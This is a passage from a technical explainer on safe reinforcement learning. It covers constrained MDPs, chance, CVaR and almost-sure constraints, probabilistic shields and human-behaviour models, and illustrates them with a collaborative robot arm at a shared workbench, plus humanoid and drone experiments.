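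*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that tries to meet the limit at every update. It searches among policies that differ only slightly from the current one for the policy with the highest reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. The theory bounds how far a single update can exceed the limit. But the update with the full guarantee takes steps too small to be practical, so CPO uses an approximation.

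In practice, the approximation can cause CPO to violate its limits. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), CPO needed roughly 1.5 million training steps before it met the limits on simulated navigation tasks. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) also attributes CPO's failure to fully meet its limits in complicated environments to approximation errors.

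More recent work tries to keep the average within the limit during training as well. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples several models of how the system might behave and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in all of them. With enough samples, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode with high probability. The method needs a starting policy that is safe for all plausible behaviour. It also assumes that the true behaviour is fixed, which would be false for a worker who gets used to the arm.

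### Why designers use it

If a designer replaces the constraint with a penalty for each contact, the penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the factory doubles the points for every part and keeps a penalty of 100 per contact. The fast motion now scores 20 − 5 = 15 and the slow one 12 − 1 = 11, so the arm always moves fast and causes 0.05 contacts per handover. A constraint would still limit the average to 0.02 contacts per handover. A safety engineer and a works council can also debate that limit without knowing how the points work.

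The formulation is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two can be added together whenever they share a discount factor, so existing learning methods work with few changes. Developers have also applied the idea to language models in a method called Safe RLHF.

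A stationary policy is easier to check than one that uses the full history, because it can be written as a table with one row for each state. For a small problem, an assessor can print the whole table and recalculate the policy's expected cost.

### What changes when a person is in the loop

The figure of 0.05 contacts for a fast handover depends on the worker as well as the arm. The CMDP, like the folded model described earlier, represents the worker's behaviour only through its transition probabilities and expected costs, which the solver treats as fixed.

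The drivers in the IIHS study looked away from the road more as they got used to the automation. If workers at the bench did the same and watched the gripper in only a fifth of handovers, the policy that is fast when workers watch would cause 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.026 contacts on average, 30% over the limit. Solving the problem again with the new share would bring the average back within the limit and reduce the reward from 8.33 points to 7. But the new policy might change the workers' habits again, so the designer would have to keep measuring how often they watch.

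Mixing the two motions can break the linear programme's assumption that a fast handover is equally dangerous however often the arm makes one. Engineers may have measured the contact rate of 0.05 in a trial where every handover was fast and everyone expected it. If the fast motion comes as a surprise one time in four, and surprise raises its contact rate to 0.08, the average rate becomes 0.0275. The designer can add the worker's expectation to the state, but then has to estimate it, because no sensor at the bench measures it directly.

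Discounting understates late harm even if people never change. With γ = 0.9, a contact at step 40 counts for about 0.015 of a contact at the start. A policy that always hits the worker exactly once, at step 40, would therefore meet a limit of 0.02. Discounting makes sense for points, since a factory may prefer parts today to parts next week, but an injury at the end of a shift hurts as much as one at the beginning.

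Wachi and colleagues let the safety cost have its own discount factor, which the designer can set close to 1. The designer can also add up the cost over a run of fixed length without discounting. With separate discount factors, however, reward and cost no longer combine into one ordinary reward. When there are many constraints, each with a different discount factor, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard.

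### A safety controller for a welding cell

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) applied Markov decision processes to a manufacturing cell at a British company. An operator and a robot arm exchange workpieces at a shared bench, and the arm carries them to a spot welder. The existing protection was an emergency stop triggered by a range finder and a light barrier. Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted a controller that could also choose milder reactions, such as slowing the arm or limiting its force, and then let work resume.

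They described each hazard as a series of phases, from inactive through active to mitigated, with a branch that leads to an accident. One of their tools turned these descriptions into a Markov decision process. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to search for the best policy and compute the probabilities of its outcomes. In their worked example, the operator enters the cell while the machines are running with probability 0.1, the range finder fails to detect the operator with probability 0.05, and an unhandled hazard leads to an accident with probability 0.2. These numbers are guesses, because they had no data from the factory.

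One of the searches they describe is a CMDP that maximises productivity while keeping expected severity and risk below stated levels. They considered only policies that never randomise. Their main experiment, however, used searches without such limits, on seven models that added one hazardous event at a time. The last model, which included all seven events, had 21,670 states, and PRISM took less than a minute for each search.

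For each policy, they calculated the probability of getting from a detected hazard back to safety without an accident. When the search maximised productivity and the chance of finishing the work but did not penalise accidents, this probability averaged 0.72 across the hazardous states of the last model and was zero in the worst state. When the search rewarded only the controller's own safety actions, the probability was 1 in every hazardous state of six of the seven models, including the last, and at least 0.95 in the remaining one.

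The perfect scores cover only hazards that the sensors have already registered, so they exclude those the range finder misses. They also assume that the controller acts before the operator does, which Gleirscher and Calinescu justify by saying that a controller is usually much faster. PRISM chose some of the operator's actions as part of the policy, so the safety result holds only for those choices, as Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge. They had not yet run the controller in the cell or its laboratory replica.

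### Meeting a user's expectations within a safety limit

People who work with a machine form expectations of what it will do, and some of the behaviour they expect is dangerous. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) uses a CMDP to make a machine behave as its user expects, as far as safety allows. The objective is to maximise a score for how well the behaviour matches those expectations, which the machine can learn by showing people pairs of trajectories and asking which one they expected. The reward for the task itself must reach a minimum, and the expected safety cost must stay under a limit. A version of CPO that handles both constraints searches for the policy. This resembles Bajcsy and Fisac's division between values and needs, since the machine must depart from the user's expectations when meeting them would exceed the safety limit.

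Hanni and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks, with three training runs each. In the first, the simulated user worried about fragile vases but did not know about some hazardous areas on the floor. Policies that followed the user's expectations without a safety constraint went through those areas. The method avoided them and kept further from the vases than the shortest safe route did.

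In the second task, the user expected the machine to press two buttons on its way to a goal, while the machine's task was only to get there efficiently. The minimum task reward was 0 and the limit on safety cost was 2.5. In an example run, the machine pressed one button and then went to the goal. Its task reward and safety cost stayed close to those of a policy trained only for the task under a safety constraint.

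They also had a robot arm help set a table. The user expected the robot to put a cup close by, but a glass stood in the way, and reaching past it would have knocked it over. The robot gently pushed the glass aside and placed the cup where the user wanted it. Under a comparison method, the robot picked up the glass and moved it first, which took more movement.

In all these tests, the researchers assumed what the user expected instead of learning it from real people. The user in the model also has expectations but takes no actions. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to balance expectations against safety, but they don't test whether people act more safely around a machine that behaves as they expect.

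### Several actors with one cost budget

When several machines work together, the designer can give each its own limit or set one limit for them all. Suppose two arms serve two workers at separate benches. Arm A is the one from the handover calculation. Arm B causes the same contacts but earns only 8 points for a fast handover. The table compares a limit of 0.02 for each arm with a shared limit of 0.04:

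| | Arm A moves fast | Arm B moves fast | Total reward | Contacts at A | Contacts at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for each arm | 25% | 25% | 13.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 shared | 50% | Never | 14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The shared budget yields more because it lets the more productive arm use all of the spare risk. As a result, the worker at bench A experiences three times as many contacts as the worker at bench B. But if both arms serve the same worker, separate limits protect less well, because two arms that each stay within 0.02 can together cause 0.04.

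Some harms have no single cause that a separate limit could address. In the setting of *Attention Actor-Critic algorithm for Multi-Agent Constrained Co-operative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each actor sees only its own state, but the costs depend on all the actors' actions together. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the Lagrangian method, which includes weighted costs in the objective, still works for a cooperating team, again with no duality gap. But the weight applies to the team's total cost, so it does not show what any one machine should change.

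*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with three robots carrying one load past an obstacle. If training penalizes all three equally for a collision, they can deadlock, even though only one needed to push in a different direction. The method measures a collision by how deeply the load overlaps the obstacle. Each time the overlap reaches a new maximum, the method divides the increase among the robots according to how strongly each one's push at that moment affected the outcome. The shares add up to the team's cost, which is not discounted over time, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

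In simulations with one obstacle, robots trained with the new method delivered the load without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of runs. A Lagrangian method that assigned every robot the full shared cost succeeded in 7.0%, and a multi-agent version of CPO never succeeded. With three obstacles, the new method's success rate fell to 3.5%. It kept the load clear of the obstacles in only 17.4% of those runs, slightly less often than the Lagrangian method did. Dividing the cost according to each robot's responsibility helps a team learn, but the trained policies were still far from safe.

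All the actors in those simulations were machines, so training could change every one of them. When one actor is a person, training can change only the machine, so the machine has to keep the combined harm within the limit. Suppose a worker at the bench causes 0.015 contacts per handover by leaning into the parked arm. Under a shared limit of 0.02, the arm can cause at most 0.005, but even its slow handover causes 0.01. No policy can then meet the limit, and attributing the worker's contacts to the worker would not prevent any of them. The designer would have to move the parking position or find a gentler motion.

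## Choosing a stricter requirement than an average

Two robot arms can cause the same average harm and still differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose one arm knocks the worker's hand in 1% of shifts, and the designer counts a knock as 1 unit of harm. Another arm crushes a hand in 0.01% of shifts, which counts as 100 units. A CMDP treats the two arms alike because it limits only the mean. Other measures separate them:

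| Harm per shift | Arm that knocks | Arm that crushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of any harm | 1% | 0.01% |
| Mean over the worst 1% of shifts | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over the worst 0.1% of shifts | 1 | 10 |
| Largest possible | 1 | 100 |

The crushing arm is a hundred times less likely to cause harm, but its mean harm over the worst 0.1% of shifts is ten times greater. A designer therefore has to decide whether frequency or severity matters more before choosing a formula.

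### Limiting the probability or the worst cases

A chance constraint limits how often the total harm X of a run exceeds some level η. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it in this form:

Pr(X > η) ≤ ε

With η = 0 and ε = 0.1%, the constraint rejects the arm that knocks and accepts the arm that crushes, because it does not account for severity. With η = 10 and ε = 0.001%, it does the opposite. A designer who worries about both kinds of injury needs a separate chance constraint for each level of severity.

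If the concern is whether the system ever enters the failure set F, the designer can use a joint chance constraint:

Pr(sₜ ∈ F at some step t of the run) ≤ ε

"Joint" means that a single probability covers all the steps together. Limiting each step separately is a much weaker requirement. An arm that fails with probability 0.1% at each of 500 independent steps fails in 39% of runs. The length of a run matters for the same reason. If a working year has 220 independent shifts, an arm that harms the worker in 1% of shifts will do so at least once in 89% of years.

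Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the mean harm over the worst fraction β of runs, and a CVaR constraint keeps it at or below a limit d. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use a formula equivalent to this one:

CVaRᵦ(X) = min over ν of (ν + E[max(0, X − ν)] / β)

The number ν marks where the worst cases begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which they exceed it. With β = 0.1%, the best ν for the arm that knocks is 1. Nothing exceeds it, so the CVaR is 1. For the arm that crushes, the best ν is 0, and the CVaR is 0.01 / 0.001 = 10.

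At β = 1% both arms have a CVaR of 1, because nothing happens in most of the crushing arm's worst 1% of shifts. So β must be close to the frequency of the harm the designer fears. Rare harms are also hard to measure. Even 100,000 shifts would contain only about ten crushed hands, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate.

Wachi and colleagues also mention limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance. Variance alone is a poor measure of safety, because if an arm hits the worker exactly three times every shift, the number of hits has zero variance.

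### From expected visits to a probability of failure

Joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation limits the expected number of steps the system spends in the failure set, which also limits the probability of failure. An ordinary CMDP can handle this constraint.

Let Aₜ be the event that the system is in F at step t, and let 1(Aₜ) equal 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not. According to Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore:

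Pr(A₀ or A₁ or … or A_T) ≤ Σ Pr(Aₜ) = Σ E[1(Aₜ)] = E[Σ 1(Aₜ)]

The first equality holds because the mean of a variable that is either 1 or 0 equals the probability that it is 1. The last expression is the expected number of unsafe steps. If a designer keeps this number at or below ε, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most ε.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose an arm enters the forbidden zone around the hand in 1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps each time. The expected number of unsafe steps per run is 0.5, so the bound on the probability of failure is 50%, although the true probability is 1%. To meet a 1% limit using this bound, the arm could enter the zone in at most 0.02% of runs.

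The bound is exact when no run contains more than one unsafe step. A designer can ensure this by counting only the first unsafe step, which requires the state to include whether the system has already failed. The sum must also be undiscounted, because discounting makes later unsafe steps count for less than 1 each, and the total can then fall below the probability of failure.

### Limits at every step and with probability one

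The survey by Wachi and colleagues compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Three of them are the CMDP's limit on expected total cost, the limit on expected visits to unsafe states and the joint chance constraint. The other four apply a limit at every step, require it with probability one, or do both:

- Average at every step: E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ for every t.
- Almost-sure limit on the total: Pr(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1.
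- Almost-sure limit at every step: Pr(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t. The survey counts this as two formulations, one with a fixed limit and one with a limit that changes over time.

Limits at every step are also called state-wise constraints. A state-wise limit on average harm prevents a policy from concentrating harm in one part of the run, such as the last minutes of a shift. It still lets one worker's good luck offset another's bad luck, which an almost-sure limit does not allow.

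A limit on a total may need to hold almost surely, not just on average. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of a cumulative constraint on an electric car, which must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. If the limit applied only on average, the car could run flat on many trips as long as it arrived with charge to spare on others. A speed limit that changes along the road, by contrast, applies at every step.

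Wachi and colleagues show that the last form in the list covers both almost-sure cases. If costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when each step costs no more than what remains of the budget. These step limits depend on what has already happened in the run, so the machine must track them. The survey has a similar result for averages, which turns the limit on expected total cost into a limit on the expected cost of each step.

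CVaR lies between the almost-sure limit and the average. For the same undiscounted total X and the same limit d:

X ≤ d with probability one ⇒ CVaRᵦ(X) ≤ d ⇒ E[X] ≤ d

The mean of the worst runs is at least the mean of all runs and at most the largest possible total. A CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint, because if CVaRᵦ(X) ≤ d, then X exceeds d in at most a fraction β of runs. None of these implications works in reverse. For example, a chance constraint alone does not limit the average, because the few runs allowed to exceed d could cause any amount of harm.

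### An average limit in a two-action task

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with a very small task in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. Going left earns 1 point, causes 1 unit of damage and returns the machine to where it was. Going right ends the run.

Suppose the expected damage must be at most 5. A policy that ignores the past goes left with a fixed probability p and makes p / (1 − p) left moves on average. The best such policy has an expected damage of exactly 5, so p = 5/6.

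The damage varies widely from run to run. It exceeds 5 units whenever the first six moves all go left, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. A sixth of runs end immediately with no damage and no points, and about one in 38 causes at least 20 units of damage.

If the damage must be at most 5 in every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. It always causes 5 units of damage and earns 5 points. The random policy also earns 5 points on average, so the stricter requirement does not lower the average score in this task. Both policies are optimal under the average limit, and a solver that searches only policies without memory will return the random one.

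Castellano and colleagues also tried a version in which going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The random policy now goes left with probability 0.89, and about one run in nine ends with no points. The almost-sure policy continues until it has caused 5 units of damage, so it never earns less than 5 points.

### Why certainty requires memory

The almost-sure policy has to count left moves, because the machine is in the same state before the first left move and after the fifth. If it goes left with any fixed probability above zero, it will sometimes make six left moves in a row. At p = 0.1 this happens once in a million runs, which is still too often for a limit that must hold with probability one. The only memoryless policy that meets the limit always goes right, and it earns nothing. The standard CMDP doesn't need this memory, as long as reward and cost share a discount factor and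 the run has no fixed end.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the machine does not have to remember the whole run. It needs one extra number, the remaining budget K, which starts at the permitted damage d and falls by one whenever damage occurs:

K₀ = d, and Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Here Dₜ₊₁ is 1 if step t causes damage and 0 otherwise. A policy that depends on the state and K can achieve as much reward as any policy that uses the full history.

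The machine also has to know how much budget an action might use up, including any damage that becomes unavoidable later. Castellano and colleagues define this minimal budget k(s, a) by a recursion:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [δ(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

The term δ is 1 if damage can occur on the way from s to s′, and 0 otherwise. The maximum accounts for the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, while the minimum reflects that the machine then chooses its safest action. A program computes k by setting all values to zero and applying the rule repeatedly until they stop changing. The machine may then take action a only if its remaining budget is at least k(s, a).

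Suppose that at the bench a slow reach never causes contact, but a fast reach can hit the worker's hand and catch the glove. Freeing the glove may then cause a second contact. The first pass gives 0 for the slow reach and 1 each for the fast reach and freeing the glove. The second pass raises the fast reach to 2, because the arm may then have to free the glove. An arm with one permitted contact left must therefore reach slowly.

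The result would be the same if the glove caught only once in a million fast reaches, because the recursion depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are. This makes the minimal budget easier to learn than an optimal policy. Suppose the designer wants to have observed every possible outcome with probability 1 − q. If the rarest has probability μ, it is enough to try each action in each state N times, where

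N ≥ (1/μ) · ln(2|S|²|A| / q)

With 100 states, 4 actions, q = 1% and a rarest outcome that has a one in a thousand chance of occurring, N is about 15,900. If that chance is one in a million, N rises to about 15.9 million. No factory can observe a worker that often in every situation, so the designer has to assume which movements are possible.

### Adding the budget to existing learning methods

Sootla and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks with continuous states and costs of any size. Their method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), adds the remaining budget z to the state:

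z₀ = d, and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ expresses what is left in terms of the next step's costs. Once z falls below zero, the machine receives a fixed penalty n at every step instead of its normal score. The method changes only the task, so it works with almost any learning algorithm.

If the penalty n were infinite, an optimal policy that avoided it would meet the limit with probability one. In practice n has to be finite, so the trained policy only approximates this. In tests on a simulated double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that broke the limit. When n was raised to 10,000 or more, some violations returned, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

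The experiments compared Sauté versions of three learning algorithms with Lagrangian versions and with CPO, both of which limit the average. On the pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions stayed within the budget in every test run, while the others sometimes exceeded it. On the double pendulum, the policies with an average limit behaved safely from some starting positions and took risks from others. At a workbench, such a policy could put one worker at greater risk than others because of where they stand.

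Sauté RL was less reliable on a harder navigation task. A few runs broke the limit, and in some others the agent abandoned the task to stay safe, which lowered the average score. A CVaR limit failed on a reaching task, and Sootla and colleagues conclude that replacing an almost-sure limit with a CVaR limit can leave a significant number of violations.

The method is meant to keep runs within the limit with probability one, but the policies were tested on 100 runs, which is too few to establish this. A policy that breaks the limit in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. The experiments therefore support only the weaker claim that violations were rare.

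### What certainty costs

In the basic two-action task, the stricter limit did not reduce the reward because the machine controlled the damage completely. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually lower the reward when harm depends on chance.

We can quantify this with the earlier handover example, in which a fast handover earns 10 points and has a 5% risk of contact, while a slow one earns 6 points and has a 1% risk. Suppose a shift has room for 200 handovers and the limit is one contact per shift.

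If the limit applies on average, the arm can make 100 slow handovers and then stop, which earns 600 points, but 26% of shifts will have two or more contacts. If the limit must hold in every shift, the arm has to stop after the first contact, since any later handover could cause another. The best policy is then to move slowly until 14 handovers remain and move fast after that. It earns about 523 points on average, so the factory loses 13% of its output to rule out a second contact.

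If the limit is zero contacts, the arm cannot make any handovers, because even the slow motion carries some risk. If the worker sometimes leans into the parked arm, no policy can meet the limit.

Some mathematical models, such as the one Vignola and colleagues use, assume Gaussian noise, which makes errors of any size possible. If such noise affects the positions of the arm and the hand, no policy can keep a minimum distance between them with probability one. The designer can then accept a small probability of failure, or assume that errors have a maximum size and justify that assumption. If the designer doesn't trust any probabilities for the worker's behaviour, even an almost-sure limit is not enough, and the guarantee has to cover every human action in a stated set.

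### Safety during training

A trained policy can satisfy its constraint even if the machine violated that constraint thousands of times while learning. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish algorithms that aim for safety only after training has converged from those that also aim for it during training. Methods that limit a total cost usually belong to the first group, and methods that impose an almost-sure limit at every step usually belong to the second.

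No method can ensure safety during training without some prior knowledge because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the system behaves.

Engineers can avoid new risks during training by using a simulator or recorded data. But the recordings show how workers behaved around the old policy, and a simulated worker is only as realistic as the model behind it. If workers respond differently to the new policy, the danger appears when the machine starts work.

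Where the designer does know the relevant probabilities, a shield can enforce a chance constraint from the first training run. A shield restricts which actions the learner may take. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first compute m(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

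m(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The usual solution method approaches the answer from below, so it would understate the danger if the program stopped early. The method used instead also provides an upper bound.

The shield then gives the machine an allowance q, the probability of failure it may still risk, which starts at the overall limit. With each action, the machine assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. Each new allowance must be at least that state's m, and their average, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed q.

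Suppose a robot has a failure allowance of 5%, and an action leads to open floor with probability 0.9 and to a ledge with probability 0.1. If the lowest achievable failure probability from the ledge is 20%, the ledge uses at least 0.1 × 20% = 2% of the 5%, leaving the open floor an allowance of up to 3% / 0.9, or about 3.3%. If that probability were 60%, the ledge would use at least 6%, which exceeds the allowance, so the robot could take the action only by choosing randomly between it and a safer action.

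Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the learner can try inside the shield stays within the overall limit. If m is exact, the best policy inside the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. If m at the starting state exceeds the limit, no safe policy exists.

They tested the shield in six simulated settings, with failure limits between 0.1% and 5%. The smallest had 81 states, and the largest, based on Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety. The shielded learner stayed within its limit throughout training and outperformed CPO and a Lagrangian method. It generally learned slightly more slowly than an unrestricted learner. In two tasks with lava it took much longer, because the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find another.

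A 1% limit still permits about 100 failures in 10,000 training runs. The proof also holds only if the transition probabilities are correct. At a shared bench, these include how often the worker reaches early, so the allowance would be wrong if the worker became less careful.

### Learned limits on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone entirely in simulation. They then ran the controllers on the real robots without further learning.

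To limit the probability of failure, they chose a cost that turns a limit on an expected total into a chance constraint. For a run of n steps and a permitted failure probability ε, the cost of a step is

1 − ε/n in an unsafe state, and −ε/n in a safe state

The expected total must be at most zero. The ε/n terms add up to ε over n steps, so the expected number of unsafe steps must be at most ε. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most ε. With ε = 10% and n = 500, a run with a single unsafe step has a total of 0.9, and offsetting it takes nine fully safe runs at −0.1 each.

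Mestres and colleagues also tried a cost that depends only on whether a run contained a failure. Learning tended to stall, possibly because such a cost gives the learner so little information. In the experiments, they used a smoothed version of the step cost, which also rewards the robot for keeping away from the edge of the safe region.

Their training method keeps each update that a standard learning algorithm proposes if the update satisfies a condition based on the estimated safety cost. Otherwise, the method looks for the closest update that satisfies the condition. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts safe never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on the errors in the estimates. If the policy starts unsafe, the excess shrinks towards that margin.

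The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl. When squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. On the walking task in simulation, the method led to far fewer violations than ordinary training and ended with similar rewards. On the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and a Lagrangian method. Ordinary training with a penalty for violations did about as well if the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied between tasks, and Mestres and colleagues had no clear way to choose it beforehand.

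The drone had to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. In simulation its rate of violations stayed low throughout training, and on the real drone the policy avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The hardware trials show that the controllers can work outside simulation, but do not measure how often the controllers fail. The trials also involved no people who could get used to the robots and change their behaviour.

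The theory does not fully cover these experiments. The number of sample runs and the step sizes did not meet the conditions of the proofs. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99, which weakens the link between the cost and the probability of failure. Mestres and colleagues derive a correction factor of about 30 for the humanoid's 500-step runs and about 2,300 for the drone's 1,000-step runs. Multiplying the intended limits of 10% and 5% by these factors gives bounds far above 100%, which put no limit on the probability of failure. A stricter cost would restore the guarantee but make the robots more cautious.

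### Matching the requirement to the harm

The table compares the requirements for a system that includes a person. Any requirement that relies on probabilities needs them for the person's actions as well as the machine's.

| Requirement | What it promises | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total (CMDP) | Mean harm stays within the limit, but single runs can be far worse | Probabilities and costs of outcomes | Harms are minor and frequent, and adding them up makes sense |
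| Average at every step | Mean harm stays within the limit at each moment | The same, for each step | Harm must not build up in one part of a run |
| Chance constraint | Failure is rare, but can be of any severity | The probability of rare failures and a stated length of run | All failures are about equally bad, and some risk is unavoidable |
| CVaR | The worst fraction of runs has a limited mean | The size and frequency of rare harms | Severity varies, and rare large harms matter most |
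| Almost-sure total | No run exceeds its budget, except with probability zero | Knowledge of which outcomes are possible, and a record of the remaining budget | Some harm is tolerable, but every run needs a cap |
| Almost-sure at every step | No step exceeds its limit, except with probability zero | Knowledge of which outcomes are possible, and a way to avoid harm in all of them | A single violation is unacceptable, and errors have a maximum size |

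## Stating what the human is assumed to do

Every guarantee for the robot arm rests on an assumption about the worker. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe a planning method that writes this dependence into the requirement itself:

φₑ ⇒ φ_g

Here φₑ describes how the robot and its surroundings, including people, are assumed to behave, and φ_g is the goal, such as "the gripper never touches a hand". The formula means "if φₑ holds, then φ_g holds". In logic, this is also true whenever φₑ is false, so once the worker breaks the assumption, the arm satisfies the formula whatever it does next. Even a policy that startles the worker into breaking the assumption would satisfy it, so an assessor has to examine φₑ as closely as the proof.

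An assumption that allows a wider range of human behaviour gives a stronger guarantee but usually makes the machine slower or more hesitant. Engineers call this conservatism, meaning that the machine loses useful performance by guarding against events that would not have happened.

### The operational design domain and the action bound

The conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) cover human behaviour as well as the surroundings. At the bench, the ODD might specify one trained adult, good lighting and no loose sleeves. For aircraft collision avoidance, Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack.

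To calculate with the behavioural part of the ODD, a designer needs a set of actions. Bajcsy and Fisac call it the predictive action bound:

aₕ ∈ Â(z) ⊆ A

A is the set of all actions the person can take, z is the machine's current information, and Â(z) is the set of actions the machine must be ready for. Â(z) can change from moment to moment. It might contain few actions while a worker has both hands inside the casing and many when a part is about to fall.

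The most cautious bound includes everything in A. The least cautious includes only normal behaviour and excludes, for instance, people knowingly doing something harmful. That exclusion depends on the machine's estimate of what the person knows. If a chatbot wrongly infers that a child knows metal is dangerous in a microwave, the bound will omit the child putting metal in one, which the chatbot should guard against.

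Nobody can list every reply a user might give in a conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest prompting a language model for varied hypothetical replies. This can reveal replies the designer overlooked, but it can't establish that the set is complete.

### Any physically possible action

The most cautious assumption is that the worker may move in any way that is physically possible. The designer assumes a top speed for the worker's hand and calculates everywhere it could reach before the robot arm stops. The guarantee holds whatever the worker intends and requires no data about the worker's habits.

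Assuming that people move faster can force the machine to stop much more often. Suppose a robot arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and travels a negligible distance in that time. A hand moving at 5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the arm would have to stop whenever a hand came within 1.5 metres. At a shared bench, a hand is nearly always that close. If the designer assumes that hands move at most 1 metre per second, the distance falls to 30 centimetres, but the guarantee no longer covers a sudden grab.

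*Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) discusses Volvo's City Safety, which reduces collisions by considering every position the vehicle could reach. At high speeds, the set of reachable positions becomes so large that the system would intervene far too often.

### Bounds learned from data

A designer can shrink the set by observing what people actually do. *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (2019) trains a model to predict the person's most likely actions at each future step. The lowest and highest of these become the limits for that step. Widening the limits by increasing amounts produces a series of nested sets, so a designer can choose how cautious to be.

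*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) starts from a probability model, keeps every action whose probability reaches a threshold δ, and treats those actions as equally possible. The machine then depends only on which actions reach the threshold, not on their exact probabilities.

The guarantee is as firm as in the worst-case approach as long as people's actions stay within the learned set. It fails when someone does something outside the set, and even a small chance of that at each step adds up over a run. The data may also come from the wrong people. A set learned from experienced workers, for example, could be too narrow for someone on their first day.

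### Probabilities, and how far to trust them

The designer can instead keep the probabilities and limit the chance of a collision. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people usually, but not always, choose the action that serves their goal best. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use it for a small drone that flies around a walking person:

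P(aₕ | s) = exp(β Q(s, aₕ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summed over the person's possible actions a

Q measures how well an action serves the person's assumed goal, such as taking the shortest path to a door. The number β sets how strongly the person favours good actions. With β = 0 every action is equally likely, and with a very large β the person almost always takes the best one.

A limit on the collision probability is reliable if the model of the human is accurate, but the model can assign high probability to a wrong prediction. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. A robot with a fixed, high β kept predicting a straight path and came dangerously close to the person.

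Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model and update it after every observed movement by Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed action | β) × old belief in β

Suppose a worker can reach straight for a tray (Q = −1) or take a detour (Q = −1.5), and the robot considers β = 0.05 and β = 10 equally plausible. It then predicts a straight reach with 75% probability. Suppose the worker takes the detour, which has a probability of 49% under the low β and 0.7% under the high one. The robot's belief in the low β rises to 99%, and its predicted probability of a straight reach drops to 51%, so it has to leave room for both movements. The worker would have to reach straight seven times in a row before the high β became more plausible than the low one, but the published method also discounts old observations, so confidence can recover sooner.

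The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, the adaptive robot did about as well as robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked around the coffee spill, it almost always kept a safe distance, arrived sooner than the other two and stayed further from the person. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

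These results do not show how people respond to the drone, because a replayed walk cannot change in response to it. The model also assumes that the person ignores the robot. Lower confidence widens the prediction, but only to movements the model includes. The drone estimates walking speed from a running average, so someone who suddenly sprints will be farther ahead than even its least confident prediction allows.

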